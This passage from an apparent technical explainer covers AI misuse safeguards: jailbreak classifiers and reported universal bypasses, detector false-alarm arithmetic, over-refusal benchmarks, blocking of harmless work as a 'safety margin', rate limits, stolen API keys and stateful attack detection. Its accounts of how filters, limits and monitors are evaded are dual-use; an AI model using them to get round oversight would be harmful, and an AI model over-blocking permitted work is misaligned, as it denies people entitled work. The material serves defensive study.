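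### Later tests and other companies

All of these figures come from Anthropic's own tests, in one domain where it can describe the forbidden content fairly precisely. Outside testers have been less reassuring. UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (December 2025) reported that UK AISI had found that safeguards had improved but that every system it tested could still be bypassed in some way.

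In February 2026, UK AISI announced that its automated testing had produced universal jailbreaks against both Constitutional Classifiers and the input classifier that guards OpenAI's GPT-5. The jailbreaks worked on questions that the testers had not used to develop them. This is consistent with the bounty results, since Anthropic had already acknowledged that experts with automated tools could succeed where bounty participants had not. Whether testing finds a universal jailbreak depends on who is testing, so finding none doesn't show that none exists.

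According to Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, OpenAI's first stage checks only whether the conversation concerns a dangerous subject, such as biology. Anthropic's first stage checks for signs of an attack. Filtering by topic is easier because it doesn't require distinguishing a student from an attacker, but it sends every biology student's homework to the more compute-intensive stage.

Safeguards can also fail because a classifier is not running. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers were off for 11 months of exchanges with its contractors, a gap the company disclosed in a risk report. As with the 128 extra tokens in the first bounty, a more accurate classifier would not have prevented this failure. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues recommend testing the system end to end for this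 reason.

### Broader domains

Anthropic faced a harder version of the problem when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, with classifiers for cybersecurity and biology in general. When a classifier flags a request, the system passes it to a less capable model instead of refusing it. In cybersecurity, the same request may come from someone defending a network or someone attacking it. Anthropic says the difference is who is doing the work and with whose authorisation. Neither the prompt nor the answer reliably contains that information, so reading them together doesn't help much.

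Anthropic responded by blocking many requests it believed were probably harmless, a practice it calls a "safety margin". *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) argues that the margin also limits the damage from jailbreaks, because a minor jailbreak may unlock only tasks that were never very dangerous.

Anthropic made this argument about a real case. Three days after the model's release, the US government put export controls on it because Amazon researchers reported that they had got past its safeguards and had it identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic suspended access for everyone. It then found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. The 99% figure covers only that technique, and the new classifier also flagged harmless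 coding and debugging requests more often. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes an early Anthropic figure that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions never fell back to the weaker model, so up to one in twenty did. By comparison, if a filter flags 0.05% of requests independently, a session of 20 requests has only a 1% chance of triggering it. The low refusal rate of the CBRN classifiers evidently didn't carry over to broader subjects.

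Biology users had the most trouble, because Anthropic had launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company rewrote the classifier's constitution to allow more harmless uses, then retrained the classifier on newly generated data. By August, biology-related fallbacks had dropped by about 85%. This supports the original claim that written rules make a classifier easy to adapt, although the work took several weeks. Fable 5 still handed over requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, so professional biologists couldn't use it for much of their research.

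Anthropic has since added a check that reads the entire conversation. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) ask the model after each answer to assess whether the conversation involves potential harm and how urgently a person should review it. This adds little computation because the model has already processed the conversation. At a 1% false positive rate, Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier rated potentially harmful and 94% of those it rated high priority.

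Those percentages measure agreement with another classifier, so they don't count harm that both missed. A false positive rate of 1% would be high for a filter that blocks answers, but more tolerable for one that helps reviewers decide what to read. Like a model's own refusals, self-assessment relies on a model that the conversation may have manipulated. Anthropic uses it alongside its other classifiers, and says that since June self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that the other methods missed.

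## False alarms, missed attacks and how detectors are tested

Suppose a provider receives a million requests, and 100 of them are attacks. Its detector catches 95% of attacks and flags 1% of legitimate requests. It raises 95 correct flags and 9,999 false ones, so only about 0.9% of its flags are correct. If every request came from a different person and the provider banned everyone it flagged, it would ban about 105 innocent people for each attacker.

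That 0.9% is the detector's precision:

precision = π*d* / (π*d* + (1 − π)*f*)

Here π is the base rate (the share of requests that are attacks), *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the false positive rate. When attacks are this rare, precision depends far more on *f* than on *d*. Catching all 100 attacks would raise precision only to 1.0%. Cutting *f* to 0.05% would leave about 500 false alarms and raise precision to 16%. For half the flags to be correct, the detector could flag only about one in 10,500 legitimate requests.

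On a balanced benchmark of 500 attacks and 500 legitimate prompts, the same detector raises 475 correct alarms and 5 false ones, for a precision of 99%. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) calculated how precision would fall as attacks became rarer for a prompt injection detector with an F1 of 0.988 on a roughly balanced test. Its precision would be 89% if one prompt in ten were an attack, 43% at one in 100, and 7% at one in 1,000.

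Precision also depends on which legitimate requests the detector receives. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) describes a detector with an AUROC of 0.88 that raised about 12 false alerts for every true one when 2% of agent runs were hijacked. It flagged 12% of ordinary harmless runs but 39% of harmless runs that resemble attacks ("hard negatives"). It also flagged 22% of failed attacks. The study counts these as false alerts, though a security team might well want to know about them.

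### Why benchmark thresholds fail in service

Developers often choose the threshold that gives the highest F1 on a labelled benchmark. F1 weights false alarms and missed attacks about equally, which can lead to a poor choice when attacks are rare. On the balanced benchmark, a lower threshold that catches 15 more attacks and adds 10 false alarms would usually raise F1. On the provider's million requests, the same change would catch three more attacks and add about 20,000 false alarms.

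A benchmark's harmless prompts may also be unlike the ones customers write. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested four detectors that use a model's internal signals, including GradSafe. They set each threshold to flag 5% of prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, then ran the detectors on prompts from real users. GradSafe flagged 8% to 30% of the harmless user prompts, depending on the model. MTK, which compares a prompt's activations with those of reference prompts, flagged 12% to 27%.

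Setting the thresholds on real prompts brought false positives back to around 5%, but the detectors then missed more attacks. MTK's average detection rate on Llama 2 fell from 96.5% to 57%. With a stricter limit of 1% false positives, none of the four detectors had an average detection rate above 42% on any model. The tests used published attacks that nobody had adapted to the detectors.

AUROC can hide this weakness. If every attack scores higher than 94% of legitimate prompts and lower than the other 6%, the AUROC is 0.94. A threshold that flags the top 5% of legitimate prompts catches no attacks, while one that flags the top 7% catches them all. MTK's results were close to this on one family of attacks against Llama 2, where its detection rate jumped from 11% to 100% as its false positive rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%.

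Fixing a detector's weakness against one attack can make it worse at catching others. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of the MTK detector's 1,600 reference prompts with examples resembling an attack it missed. On Llama 3, detection of that attack rose from 0.2% to 100%, but the average detection rate for the other 11 attack families fell from 79% to 73%. On Mistral's model, the same change reduced detection of the targeted attack, and the average for the others fell from 47% to 10%. A developer who patches a detector this way should rerun the whole test, not just the part that failed.

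### Comparisons of guardrails

Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"), compared 13 guardrail configurations on security, efficiency and utility. They measured security by how many attacks got past the guardrail and how many produced a harmful answer, efficiency by added delay and memory, and utility by the false positive rate on two sets of harmless prompts. The table gives averages over nine attacks on a Llama 3 model, with each configuration's overall rank.

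| Guardrail | Attacks that passed the guardrail | Attacks that produced a harmful answer | Overall rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 23.7% | – |
| Perplexity filter | 95.8% | 23.9% | 9 |
| SmoothLLM | 49.0% | 30.3% | 12 |
| Llama Guard, prompt only | 70.4% | 22.7% | 7 |
| Llama Guard, with the answer | 22.5% | 22.5% | 2 |
| Prompt Guard | 59.7% | 16.3% | 1 |
| GuardReasoner, prompt only | 28.0% | 13.5% | 13 |
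| GuardReasoner, with the answer | 14.1% | 14.1% | 11 |

Llama Guard blocked about 30% of attacks by checking only the prompt, but this reduced the rate of harmful answers by only one percentage point because the model already refused most of those attacks. SmoothLLM increased the average rate of harmful answers, entirely because of one attack that was spread over several messages.

The overall ranking is a poor guide to which guardrail to buy because it gives equal weight to five scores, three of which measure delay, memory and false positives. The prompt-only version of GuardReasoner, which writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, allowed the fewest harmful answers but ranked last. The perplexity filter ranked four places higher even though it missed almost every attack. A travel agency and a provider worried about weapons would weight these scores very differently.

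Commercial filters vary just as much. Unit 42's *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?* compared three unnamed cloud platforms in early 2025, using 1,000 harmless prompts and 123 known jailbreaks. All three platforms ran the same model, with their filters at the strictest settings. Unit 42 belongs to Palo Alto Networks, which sells AI security products.

| Platform | Harmless prompts blocked by the input filter | Jailbreaks blocked by the input filter |
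|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 (0.1%) | 65 (53%) |
| 2 | 6 (0.6%) | 112 (91%) |
| 3 | 131 (13.1%) | 114 (92%) |

Platform 3 caught two more jailbreaks than Platform 2 and blocked 125 more harmless prompts, most of them mathematics questions. All three platforms blocked at least one harmless request to review code.

A thousand harmless prompts are too few to confirm a very low false positive rate. A filter that wrongly flags 0.3% of harmless prompts has a 5% chance of flagging none of the thousand. On a million harmless prompts, it would raise about 3,000 false alarms.

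Vendors' comparisons often leave out the false positive rate. Goehausen and Sousa (2026), in *Gate AI*, criticise this and the practice of tuning a detector's threshold separately for each benchmark. They have a commercial interest, since the detector they test, Gate, is their own company's. They ran it on 12,111 samples from 16 public benchmarks, using the same threshold for all of them, and it caught 95.4% of attacks with 1.0% false positives. At a looser threshold, it caught 98.9% with 4.2% false positives. For a business with 10,000 legitimate prompts a day, the looser threshold would mean about 420 false alarms a day instead of 100.

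Reporting both settings is good practice, but the figures still make Gate look better than it is. Gate trained on other samples from the same benchmarks, and many of its competitors may not have. About 73% of the samples were attacks, so a program that flagged everything would score an F1 of 84%. In some comparisons, Goehausen and Sousa also retuned Gate's threshold on the same samples they then scored, which they acknowledge slightly inflates its results.

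Independent tests can contradict each other too. *TRACE* reports that Google's ShieldGemma models wrongly flagged safe text much more often than they missed unsafe text. *Safety-Flag* (2026) found the opposite for the 9-billion-parameter version, which had a false positive rate of 3.8% and missed 50.2% of harmful items. *ExpGuard* (2026) reports that the same version caught 20.5% of harmful prompts about finance, medicine and law at a false positive rate of 1%. But in *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026), a smaller version blocked more than 98% of harmful medical queries and only 1.3% of harmless ones.

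The tests used different versions, thresholds and definitions of "unsafe", so the results may all be accurate. None of them shows what ShieldGemma would do on a particular website.

### Tests of over-blocking

Some benchmarks consist mainly of harmless prompts that look dangerous. *XSTest* (2023) tests whether models refuse such prompts, and attributes many wrong refusals to models overreacting to particular words. For example, a question about how to blow up a balloon shares a phrase with questions about explosives. XSTest has 250 handwritten prompts, and newer models soon answered nearly all of them.

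*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) automated the process to produce 80,000 prompts. A model with few safety restrictions wrote harmful requests and rewrote each one into several harmless ones. Three other models then voted on whether the results were safe. In the researchers' own example, about 1.8% of the prompts that pass the vote would still be harmful. The benchmark counts refusing one of these as a mistake, even though refusal is the correct response.

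Across 32 models, the ones that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89 (1 means identical rankings). The researchers measured this on about 1,000 difficult prompts, chosen because several leading models had refused them, so the refusal rates are much higher than ordinary users would experience.

The NotInject test set applies the same idea to injection detectors. To build it, Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, identified words that are more common in attacks than in ordinary prompts, such as "ignore". They then had a model write 339 harmless sentences, each containing one, two or three of these words. One detector flagged a programmer's question about whether to ignore a warning in some code. Four open-source detectors each classified fewer than 60% of the sentences correctly.

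Newer guards raise fewer false alarms on NotInject's sentences. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that Qwen3Guard flagged none of the sentences with one trigger word and 3.5% of those with three, while IBM's Granite guard flagged 1.8% and 10.6%. A guard that never flags anything would get a perfect score on NotInject, so developers also need to know how many attacks a guard detects.

A detector that rarely flags harmless prompts in an over-blocking test may still flag many real ones. Shire and Kim trained three injection detectors and tested them on two sets of harmless prompts about security and AI. They wrote one set themselves and took the other from public collections, mostly of people's conversations with chatbots. Their best detector wrongly flagged 48% of the first set and 31% of the second. After they retrained it with 419 additional harmless examples similar to the first set,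 it flagged only 0.1% of the first set but still 31% of the second.

Changing the threshold didn't solve the problem either. At thresholds that kept F1 at 0.95 or above, none of the three detectors averaged a false positive rate below 23% on the public prompts. In one training run, the best detector was confidently wrong about roughly a third of all the harmless security prompts, scoring them above 0.9. Shire and Kim suspect that the detectors learned to associate security vocabulary with attacks, though they haven't tested this directly. Training on harmless examples that resemble the public prompts might work better, but they haven't tried it.

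### Fixed tests and adaptive attackers

A fixed test set gives every detector the same prompts, so developers can compare products and check whether an update has made one worse. Its results become less informative as the prompts spread. Goehausen and Sousa think popular injection benchmarks have almost certainly entered the training data of the models behind most modern detectors. A fixed set also can't show what happens when an attacker sees a prompt fail and tries something else.

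Wang and colleagues found that GuardReasoner's prompt-only version reduced the rate of harmful answers from 23% to 14% on a fixed set of multi-message attacks. Against another multi-message attack that adapted after failures, the rate was 91% without GuardReasoner and 92% with it. The second attack succeeded far more often even without GuardReasoner, so adaptation may not explain the whole difference between the two results.

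Red teaming by people who adapt their attacks needs different measures. One is time-to-break, the amount of work needed to find the first successful attack. If nobody succeeds, the test gives only a minimum for that work, and a short test can give false reassurance. Anthropic's public challenge would have reported no complete break if it had ended after five days instead of seven. Total hours can also mislead, because a hundred people who each spend an hour may all try the same obvious ideas, while one person with a hundred hours can build on earlier attempts.

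Vulnerabilities per query, the measure Anthropic used in its bug bounties, shows how often attacks succeed for a given amount of traffic. A provider can use it to estimate how many failed attempts its monitoring might record before one succeeds. But the result depends on how the testers work.

Suppose one tester finds a vulnerability after 40 hours and 1,000 handwritten prompts, and another finds one in a different system after two hours and 100,000 automated prompts. The second system looks 100 times safer if measured by vulnerabilities per thousand queries (0.01 versus 1), but 20 times weaker if measured by the time taken to break it. A useful report therefore gives both figures, along with the testers' skills and tools, what they knew about the defence, and what counted as a success.

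### Costs to legitimate users

Guardrails delay every legitimate user. Most of those Wang and colleagues tested added no more than half a second, but the slowest added much more. Gate's median check takes 53 milliseconds, but about one request in ten needs a second analysis, and the slowest 5% of checks take at least 571 milliseconds. The average is 104 milliseconds, so an AI agent that makes 30 model calls in a row would wait about three extra seconds.

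Some users get many more false alarms than others. The best detector from Shire and Kim flagged 1.2% of ordinary harmless prompts, but 31% of harmless public prompts about security and AI. If prompts like the second group made up 2% of a site's legitimate traffic, they would cause about a third of its false alarms. The site's average false positive rate would still be below 2%, so its owner might not notice that the tool was almost unusable for security staff.

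False alarms also affect patients and doctors. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, a small version of Llama Guard blocked 6.4% of harmless clinical questions. Even correct blocks had a drawback, because the filter returned a standard refusal before the model could write a more helpful one. Someone who asks about a dangerous dose may need an explanation of the risk and directions to urgent care.

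Guardrails also work poorly in some languages. When Wang and colleagues tested 315 harmful prompts in Bengali, the prompt-only version of Llama Guard let 95% through and Prompt Guard let them all through. The Llama 3 model behind the guardrails gave harmful answers to only 4% of the prompts even with no guardrails, but a model with weaker safeguards might have answered more. Lowering the detection threshold for Bengali might catch more harmful prompts, but it could also block more ordinary questions. The study did not measure this effect because it included no harmless Bengali prompts.

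False alarms can also expose private conversations to reviewers. In the example of a million requests, a detector with a 1% false positive rate raises 10,094 flags. At two minutes each, people would need about 336 hours to review one day's flags, and more than 99% of the prompts they read would come from legitimate users. Some of those prompts could contain medical details or a company's unpublished code. At a false positive rate of 0.05%, review would take about 20 hours, but 84% of the prompts would still be legitimate. The provider also has to store prompts long enough to review them, which conflicts with the zero retention that some customers require.

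### Escalation, appeals and verified access

Providers can reduce the harm from false alarms by escalating a flagged request instead of refusing it immediately. If a second check still flags 95% of the attacks the first one caught and clears 95% of the false alarms, the 10,094 flags fall to about 590, of which 90 are attacks, and precision rises from 0.9% to 15%. This assumes that the two checks make independent mistakes. A harmless question about malware may look suspicious to both, so security staff would benefit less than most users. Passing flagged requests to a weaker model, as Anthropic does with Fable 5, gives those users an answer, though it may not be good enough for their work.

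Appeals let users correct mistakes that the provider would otherwise miss. They also provide examples of false alarms from real traffic, which help in setting thresholds. But a decision after two days doesn't help someone who needed an answer immediately, and a program calling an API can't explain a request to a reviewer. Many people won't bother to appeal, so a provider that counts only successful appeals will underestimate its false positive rate. Reviewers also need the original prompt, so a customer with zero retention may have to send it again.

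With verified access, a provider checks who a professional is and what work they do, then relaxes some filters for their account. In cybersecurity, for example, the provider can ask for evidence that the work is authorised, which a prompt doesn't reliably contain.

Verification also lowers the base rate of attacks. If it reduces them from 100 to one per million requests, a detector with a 1% false positive rate will raise about 10,000 false alarms for each attack. Blocking every flagged request then makes little sense, but the provider can still log flagged requests and keep its strictest filters for output that nobody should receive.

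The verification scheme works best for people with an employer who can vouch for them. Students, independent researchers and staff at small organisations may find it harder to prove what they do, and everyone who applies must give the provider more personal information. Because verification applies to the account rather than to each person who uses it, somebody who steals a verified professional's API key also gets the relaxed filters. The provider therefore still has to watch for changes in how the account is used.

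## Rate limits and quotas

Rate limits usually cap usage over short periods, while quotas cap totals over longer ones, such as a month's spending. Neither depends on a request's content, so both can slow an attacker whose prompts get past every filter, but they restrict honest customers in the same way.

### The token bucket

In the token bucket algorithm, a bucket holds up to *B* credits and refills at a steady rate *r*. When a request that needs *c* credits arrives, the gateway checks the bucket. If it holds at least *c* credits, the gateway deducts them and passes the request on. Otherwise, it returns an error. A full bucket stops refilling, so a customer can't save up a week of unused credits. Engineers call the credits "tokens", but they are different from the tokens of text that a model reads and writes.

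For each bucket, the gateway stores only the credit left after the last request and the time of that request. Suppose the capacity *B* is 20 credits and the refill rate *r* is 60 a minute, or one a second. If the bucket held 5 credits after the last request, eight seconds ago, it now holds 13. If it held 15, it now holds 20, because the other 3 credits would exceed its capacity.

Over any period *T*, a customer can spend only the credit that was in the bucket at the start (at most *B*) and the credit added since (at most *rT*). The ceiling is therefore

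total credit spent ≤ *B* + *rT*

If each request uses one credit, the customer can make at most 20 + 60 × 10 = 620 requests in ten minutes. Over a day, the maximum is 86,420. The initial 20 hardly matter over that period, so *r* controls long-term use, while *B* controls bursts.

A simpler method is to count requests and reset the counter every minute. With a limit of 60, a customer could send 60 requests in the last second of one minute and 60 more in the first second of the next. The bucket would allow at most 22 in those two seconds. Anthropic's *Rate limits* documentation says that the Claude API uses a token bucket and may enforce a limit of 60 requests a minute as one a second. A program that sends all 60 at once can therefore get errors even though its average is within the limit.

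### Tokens, concurrency and spending

Request counts are a poor measure of generative model use because one request can cost thousands of times as much as another. At $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, a 50-token question with a 20-token answer costs $0.0003. A 20,000-token report on 500,000 tokens of documents costs $1.20, or 4,000 times as much.

Providers limit text tokens as well as requests, which they can do by deducting one credit for each token in a request. Anthropic has separate limits for input and output tokens. A model can process many input tokens at once but generates output one token at a time, so input and output put different loads on the hardware.

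Output is harder to count than input because nobody knows how long an answer will be until the model finishes it. Anthropic counts output tokens as the model writes them. OpenAI counts the larger of the maximum answer length the developer allows and an estimate based on the length of the request. Under OpenAI's method, a developer who allows 8,000 tokens for answers that need only 200 may use up the limit 40 times faster than necessary.

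For most models, Anthropic's input token limits exclude input read from a cache, such as a system prompt that the travel agency resends with every question. A customer with a limit of 2 million input tokens a minute can therefore send 10 million if 80% of them are read from the cache.

A concurrency limit caps how many requests can be in progress at once. The average number in progress is the rate of arrival multiplied by the average time each request takes. At 60 requests a minute, an average of two are in progress if each takes two seconds, and 300 if each takes five minutes. Google's Gemini API allows 100 concurrent requests for batch jobs, which run in the background.

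Spending limits combine a customer's usage into one figure, even when the customer uses several models with different prices. Google limits some Gemini customers to spending $10 or $200 in any ten minutes, depending on their tier. Providers and customers can also set monthly caps.

### Published limits

Large providers sort customers into tiers and raise a customer's limits as the customer builds a history of use or payment. In the table, Google's figures are from July 2026 and the others are from late November and early December.

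| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google (Gemini API) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard paid tiers | Start, Build, Scale | Build, Launch, Grow | Tiers 1, 2 and 3 |
| How customers move up | Usage history and account standing | Total credit purchases | Total spending and time since first payment |
| Main measures | Requests, input tokens and output tokens per minute | Requests and tokens, per minute and per day | Requests per minute and per day; input tokens per minute; spending per ten minutes |
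| Monthly spending cap | $500, $1,000 or $200,000 | Set for each organisation | $250, $2,000, or $20,000 to more than $100,000 |
| Who shares a limit | Everyone in an organisation | Everyone in an organisation or project | Everyone in a project; the monthly cap covers a billing account |

Anthropic publishes the most detailed figures of the three. Customers on its Start tier can send Claude Opus 5.5 up to 4,000 requests and 2 million input tokens per minute, and receive up to 400,000 output tokens per minute. On the Scale tier, the limits per minute are 13,000 requests, 10 million input tokens and 2 million output tokens. Anthropic may start new organisations in an Evaluation tier with lower limits, partly to prevent fraud.

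For small customers, the monthly spending cap matters more than the per-minute limits. At $10 per million output tokens, a Start customer who used the full 400,000 tokens allowed each minute would spend $4 a minute and reach the $500 cap in about two hours.

OpenAI also limits how quickly use can grow. Once a customer reaches 1 million input tokens a minute, OpenAI advises increasing traffic by no more than 50% every 15 minutes. Growing to 10 million tokens a minute would take six increases. A sudden surge could hit this limit whether it came from a stolen key or a successful advertising campaign.

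Customers of Google's Vertex AI platform need approval for a larger quota, and Google won't adjust some quotas at all, according to *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI models in use.

### Repeated attempts

Rate limits can make jailbreaks less likely by restricting how many times somebody can try. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

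P = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

The term (1 − *p*)^*n* is the chance that every attempt fails. Suppose *p* is 0.001, so one attempt in a thousand succeeds.

| Attempts allowed | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 620 (ten minutes with the example bucket) | 46.2% |
| 4,000 (one minute at Anthropic's Start limit) | 98.2% |

The formula assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, but real attempts are often neither. If a filter always gives the same prompt the same score, sending it a hundred times is no more likely to succeed than sending it once, and the formula overstates the risk. If an attacker learns from each failure, the chance of success rises with each attempt, so using a *p* measured on first attempts understates the risk.

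Even if attempts are not independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is at most *np*, where *p* is the average chance of success per attempt. For example, ten attempts with an average chance of 0.001 have at most a 1% chance of producing a success. If a better filter cuts *p* to a tenth, the provider can allow ten times as many attempts without raising this upper bound.

Ordinary rate limits are far too loose to keep *n* this low. In the last round of Anthropic's bug bounty, red-teamers used about 198,000 queries to find one high-risk vulnerability. At 4,000 requests a minute, that would take about 50 minutes. A spending cap would be more of an obstacle. At half a cent each, the queries would cost $990, almost twice what a Start customer can spend in a month.

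### Stolen keys and runaway bills

Limits are better suited to consumption abuse, where the harm comes from the amount of use. The overnight script that asked the travel assistant for enormous packing lists sent only about 14 requests a minute, so a limit of 60 requests a minute would not affect it. But its answers added up to about 700,000 output tokens a minute, well above the 400,000 that Anthropic allows a Start customer. The agency could do even better by capping each answer at 1,000 tokens, which would reduce the cost of the same 10,000 requests from $5,000 to at most $100.

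The agency also needs its own limits for individual visitors, because the provider's limits apply to all visitors combined. OpenAI recommends a daily, weekly or monthly limit for each user, with a hard cap or a manual review for anyone who exceeds it.

Stolen keys can cause much larger losses. Sysdig, a cloud security company, says "LLMjacking", the use of stolen credentials to run AI models at someone else's expense, emerged in May 2024. Thieves now resell the access. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports that investigators at Google and its security business Mandiant found one service that charged its customers about $60 a month for unlimited use of advanced models, while a victim company faced almost $1 million in costs.

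In another case from the same investigation, thieves made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours, or a little over 1,000 a minute. That is about a quarter of the per-minute request limit that Anthropic sets for Start customers using Opus 5.5. A request limit high enough for a growing business may not stop theft on this scale.

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported a theft of its API credits. In March 2026, one of its researchers was running AI agents on a server whose login check had silently failed. An attacker got an API key from one of the agents and used about $600,000 of credits over three weeks. The model's developer had given METR the credits for free, so METR saw no growing bill that might have alerted it. METR also could not set a spending limit on the key.

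METR saw signs of heavy use but had reasons to overlook them. Its staff often run large evaluations and were used to rate-limit errors, many of which were spurious. Not all of them could see on the usage dashboard which requests the provider had rejected for exceeding a limit. Rate-limit errors can reveal a theft only if they are rare enough for someone to investigate them. METR has since added spending alerts to its keys where it can.

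A small company can face a ruinous bill within days. Tech Newsday's *API key breach triggers $82K Gemini bill for developer team* (2026) describes a company in Mexico that usually spent about $180 a month. In February 2026, somebody used its API key to run up $82,314 in charges in roughly two days. Google introduced monthly spending caps for individual Gemini projects on 16 March, according to PPC Land's *Google finally adds Gemini API spend caps after billing chaos hit devs* (2026).

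The spending caps that come with a tier may be too high to protect a small customer. Google moves customers into Tier 3 once they have paid $1,000 in total and 30 days have passed since their first payment. A company that spends $180 a month would qualify after six months, and its monthly cap would rise to at least $20,000, more than 100 times its usual bill. It would need to set a lower cap itself.

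A spending cap can also cause an outage after a theft. When an Anthropic customer reaches the tier's monthly cap, the API stops working until the next month unless the customer gets a higher limit. A thief who uses up the travel agency's allowance by the third of the month could leave its website without an assistant for weeks. The agency can limit the damage by dividing its account into workspaces, each with its own key and cap. If the assistant normally costs $1,500 a month, a $2,000 cap on its workspace leaves room for a busy month and keeps money available for the agency's other programs.

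### The cost of copying a model

Google reported in February 2026 that it had seen private-sector entities frequently attempt model extraction. Limits make extraction slower and more expensive, but published limits may not do so by much. In the earlier example, a company collects a hundred thousand recipes to train its own model. At 500 output tokens each, the recipes total 50 million tokens. A Start customer could collect them in 125 minutes at the full rate, and at $10 per million tokens they would cost $500, exactly the monthly cap.

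If the provider cut the limit to 10,000 output tokens a minute, collecting the recipes would take about three and a half days, which is unlikely to discourage a company that wants a model of its own. The travel agency would suffer more. It answers 10,000 questions a day, so it needs about 3,500 output tokens a minute on average. In an hour four times as busy, it would need about 14,000, and some of its customers would get errors.

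### Many accounts and slow use

A limit applies to an identity, such as an account, and one person may control several identities. A person with *k* accounts, each with its own bucket, can make up to *k*(*B* + *rT*) requests. With the example bucket, fifty accounts could make 31,000 requests in ten minutes instead of 620.

Drawing on several accounts is common in software that turns free access to AI products into unofficial APIs. *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 513 open-source projects of this kind. It traced 1,588 routes from them to 64 services and found account selection or rotation on 304 of the routes (19.1%). The study covered free access, so it doesn't show how often people do the same with paid APIs.

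Most of the services have rules against this kind of use. Of the 62 services whose terms Hou and colleagues could find, 58 prohibited at least one of the practices they examined, 48 restricted account sharing, and 35 restricted multiple accounts or repeated claims on free allowances. These terms give a provider grounds to close an account, but it must first detect the violation.

The opposite problem occurs when many people share one identity. If one of the travel agency's customers abuses the assistant and the provider tightens the agency's limit, all the other customers get slower service.

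Rate limits also do little to stop slow, persistent attacks. An attacker who sends one request a minute stays well under the example limit of 60 but makes 43,200 requests in 30 days. If one in a thousand succeeds, about 43 will get through. A limit low enough to prevent this would make the service useless to almost everyone else, so providers have to detect slow abuse in other ways.

### Limits on payers, networks and flagged requests

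Providers can make extra identities less useful by applying limits to whoever pays. Anthropic's limits cover an entire organisation, so creating more keys doesn't increase them. Google applies request limits to each project but sets a customer's tier and monthly cap by billing account, so projects on the same billing account share one monthly cap.

Someone who wants more quota must then open more billing accounts and wait for each to qualify for a higher tier. Getting fifty accounts into Google's Tier 3 would take at least 30 days and $50,000 in payments. That money would buy $50,000 worth of service, so the main deterrents are the delay and the need for payment details that the provider can check. Neither deters a thief with a stolen key, because the key comes with the victim's tier and payment history.

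A provider can apply one limit to all accounts that use the same payment card, but this may unfairly restrict a university whose departments share a card. Limits on network addresses are useful for free services, which may have no card to check, but like address blocking, they also affect innocent people who share an address. Providers can look for other evidence that one operator runs several accounts.

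Providers can also limit flagged requests much more tightly than ordinary ones. Suppose a provider pauses an account at its tenth flagged request in a day, and its detector flags 95% of jailbreak attempts. An attacker would get about ten or eleven attempts before the pause. If *p* is 0.001, the chance of a success that day is about 1%, compared with 98% after 4,000 requests in one minute. If the account reopened automatically every morning, the chance would grow to about 27% over 30 days, so the pause should last until somebody has reviewed the account.

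This limit would rarely affect a small customer. With 10,000 legitimate requests a day and a false positive rate of 0.05%, the travel agency would average five false flags a day. If the false flags occurred independently, the agency would reach ten on about one day a month. But a customer with a million requests a day would get about 500 false flags and lose access every day.

The provider could instead limit flagged requests to a share of each customer's traffic. That would be fairer to large customers, but if a customer sends a million requests, one abusive user would hardly change the share. A business with many users can solve this by counting flags separately for each user and pausing only the one responsible.

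## Detecting abuse across many requests and accounts

In the example of the provider that forbids revealing film endings, suppose a user asks three questions about a murder mystery in separate chats: whose costume has a bloodstain, which actor didn't return for the sequel, and who inherits the house. A filter that judges one exchange at a time might allow all three, but together the answers reveal the ending.

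A stateful detector keeps a record of earlier requests and compares new ones with it. It can detect abuse that isn't evident in any single request, including abuse slow enough to stay under every rate limit.

### Near-identical images

Researchers developed stateful detection for image classifiers. An attacker can search for a tiny change that makes a classifier label a photo of a dog as a cat. If the classifier returns only labels, the search usually takes thousands of queries, most of them slight variations on one photo.

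Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, stored each account's recent queries and compared every new one with them. A neural network, *E*, turned each image into a list of 256 numbers, so that similar-looking images got similar lists. The detector then calculated the average distance between a new image *q* and the 50 most similar images in the account's history:

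*D*(*q*) = (1/50) Σ |*E*(*q*) − *E*(*qᵢ*)|

It flagged the query if this distance fell below a threshold. The researchers chose a threshold that would flag 0.1% of ordinary images submitted in random order. After each detection, the provider would close the account and clear its history.

Both attacks tested against the detector still succeeded. One took about 14,700 queries and set off 288 detections, while the other took about 325,000 and set off 6,377. Both were detected once every 51 queries, which is about as often as possible because the detector needs 50 stored queries for comparison. An attacker would therefore need hundreds or thousands of accounts to fool the classifier once. That would deter attackers only if opening an account requires something like a valid credit card or phone number. The detector also can't catch an attack developed entirely on the attacker's own copy of a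 similar model.

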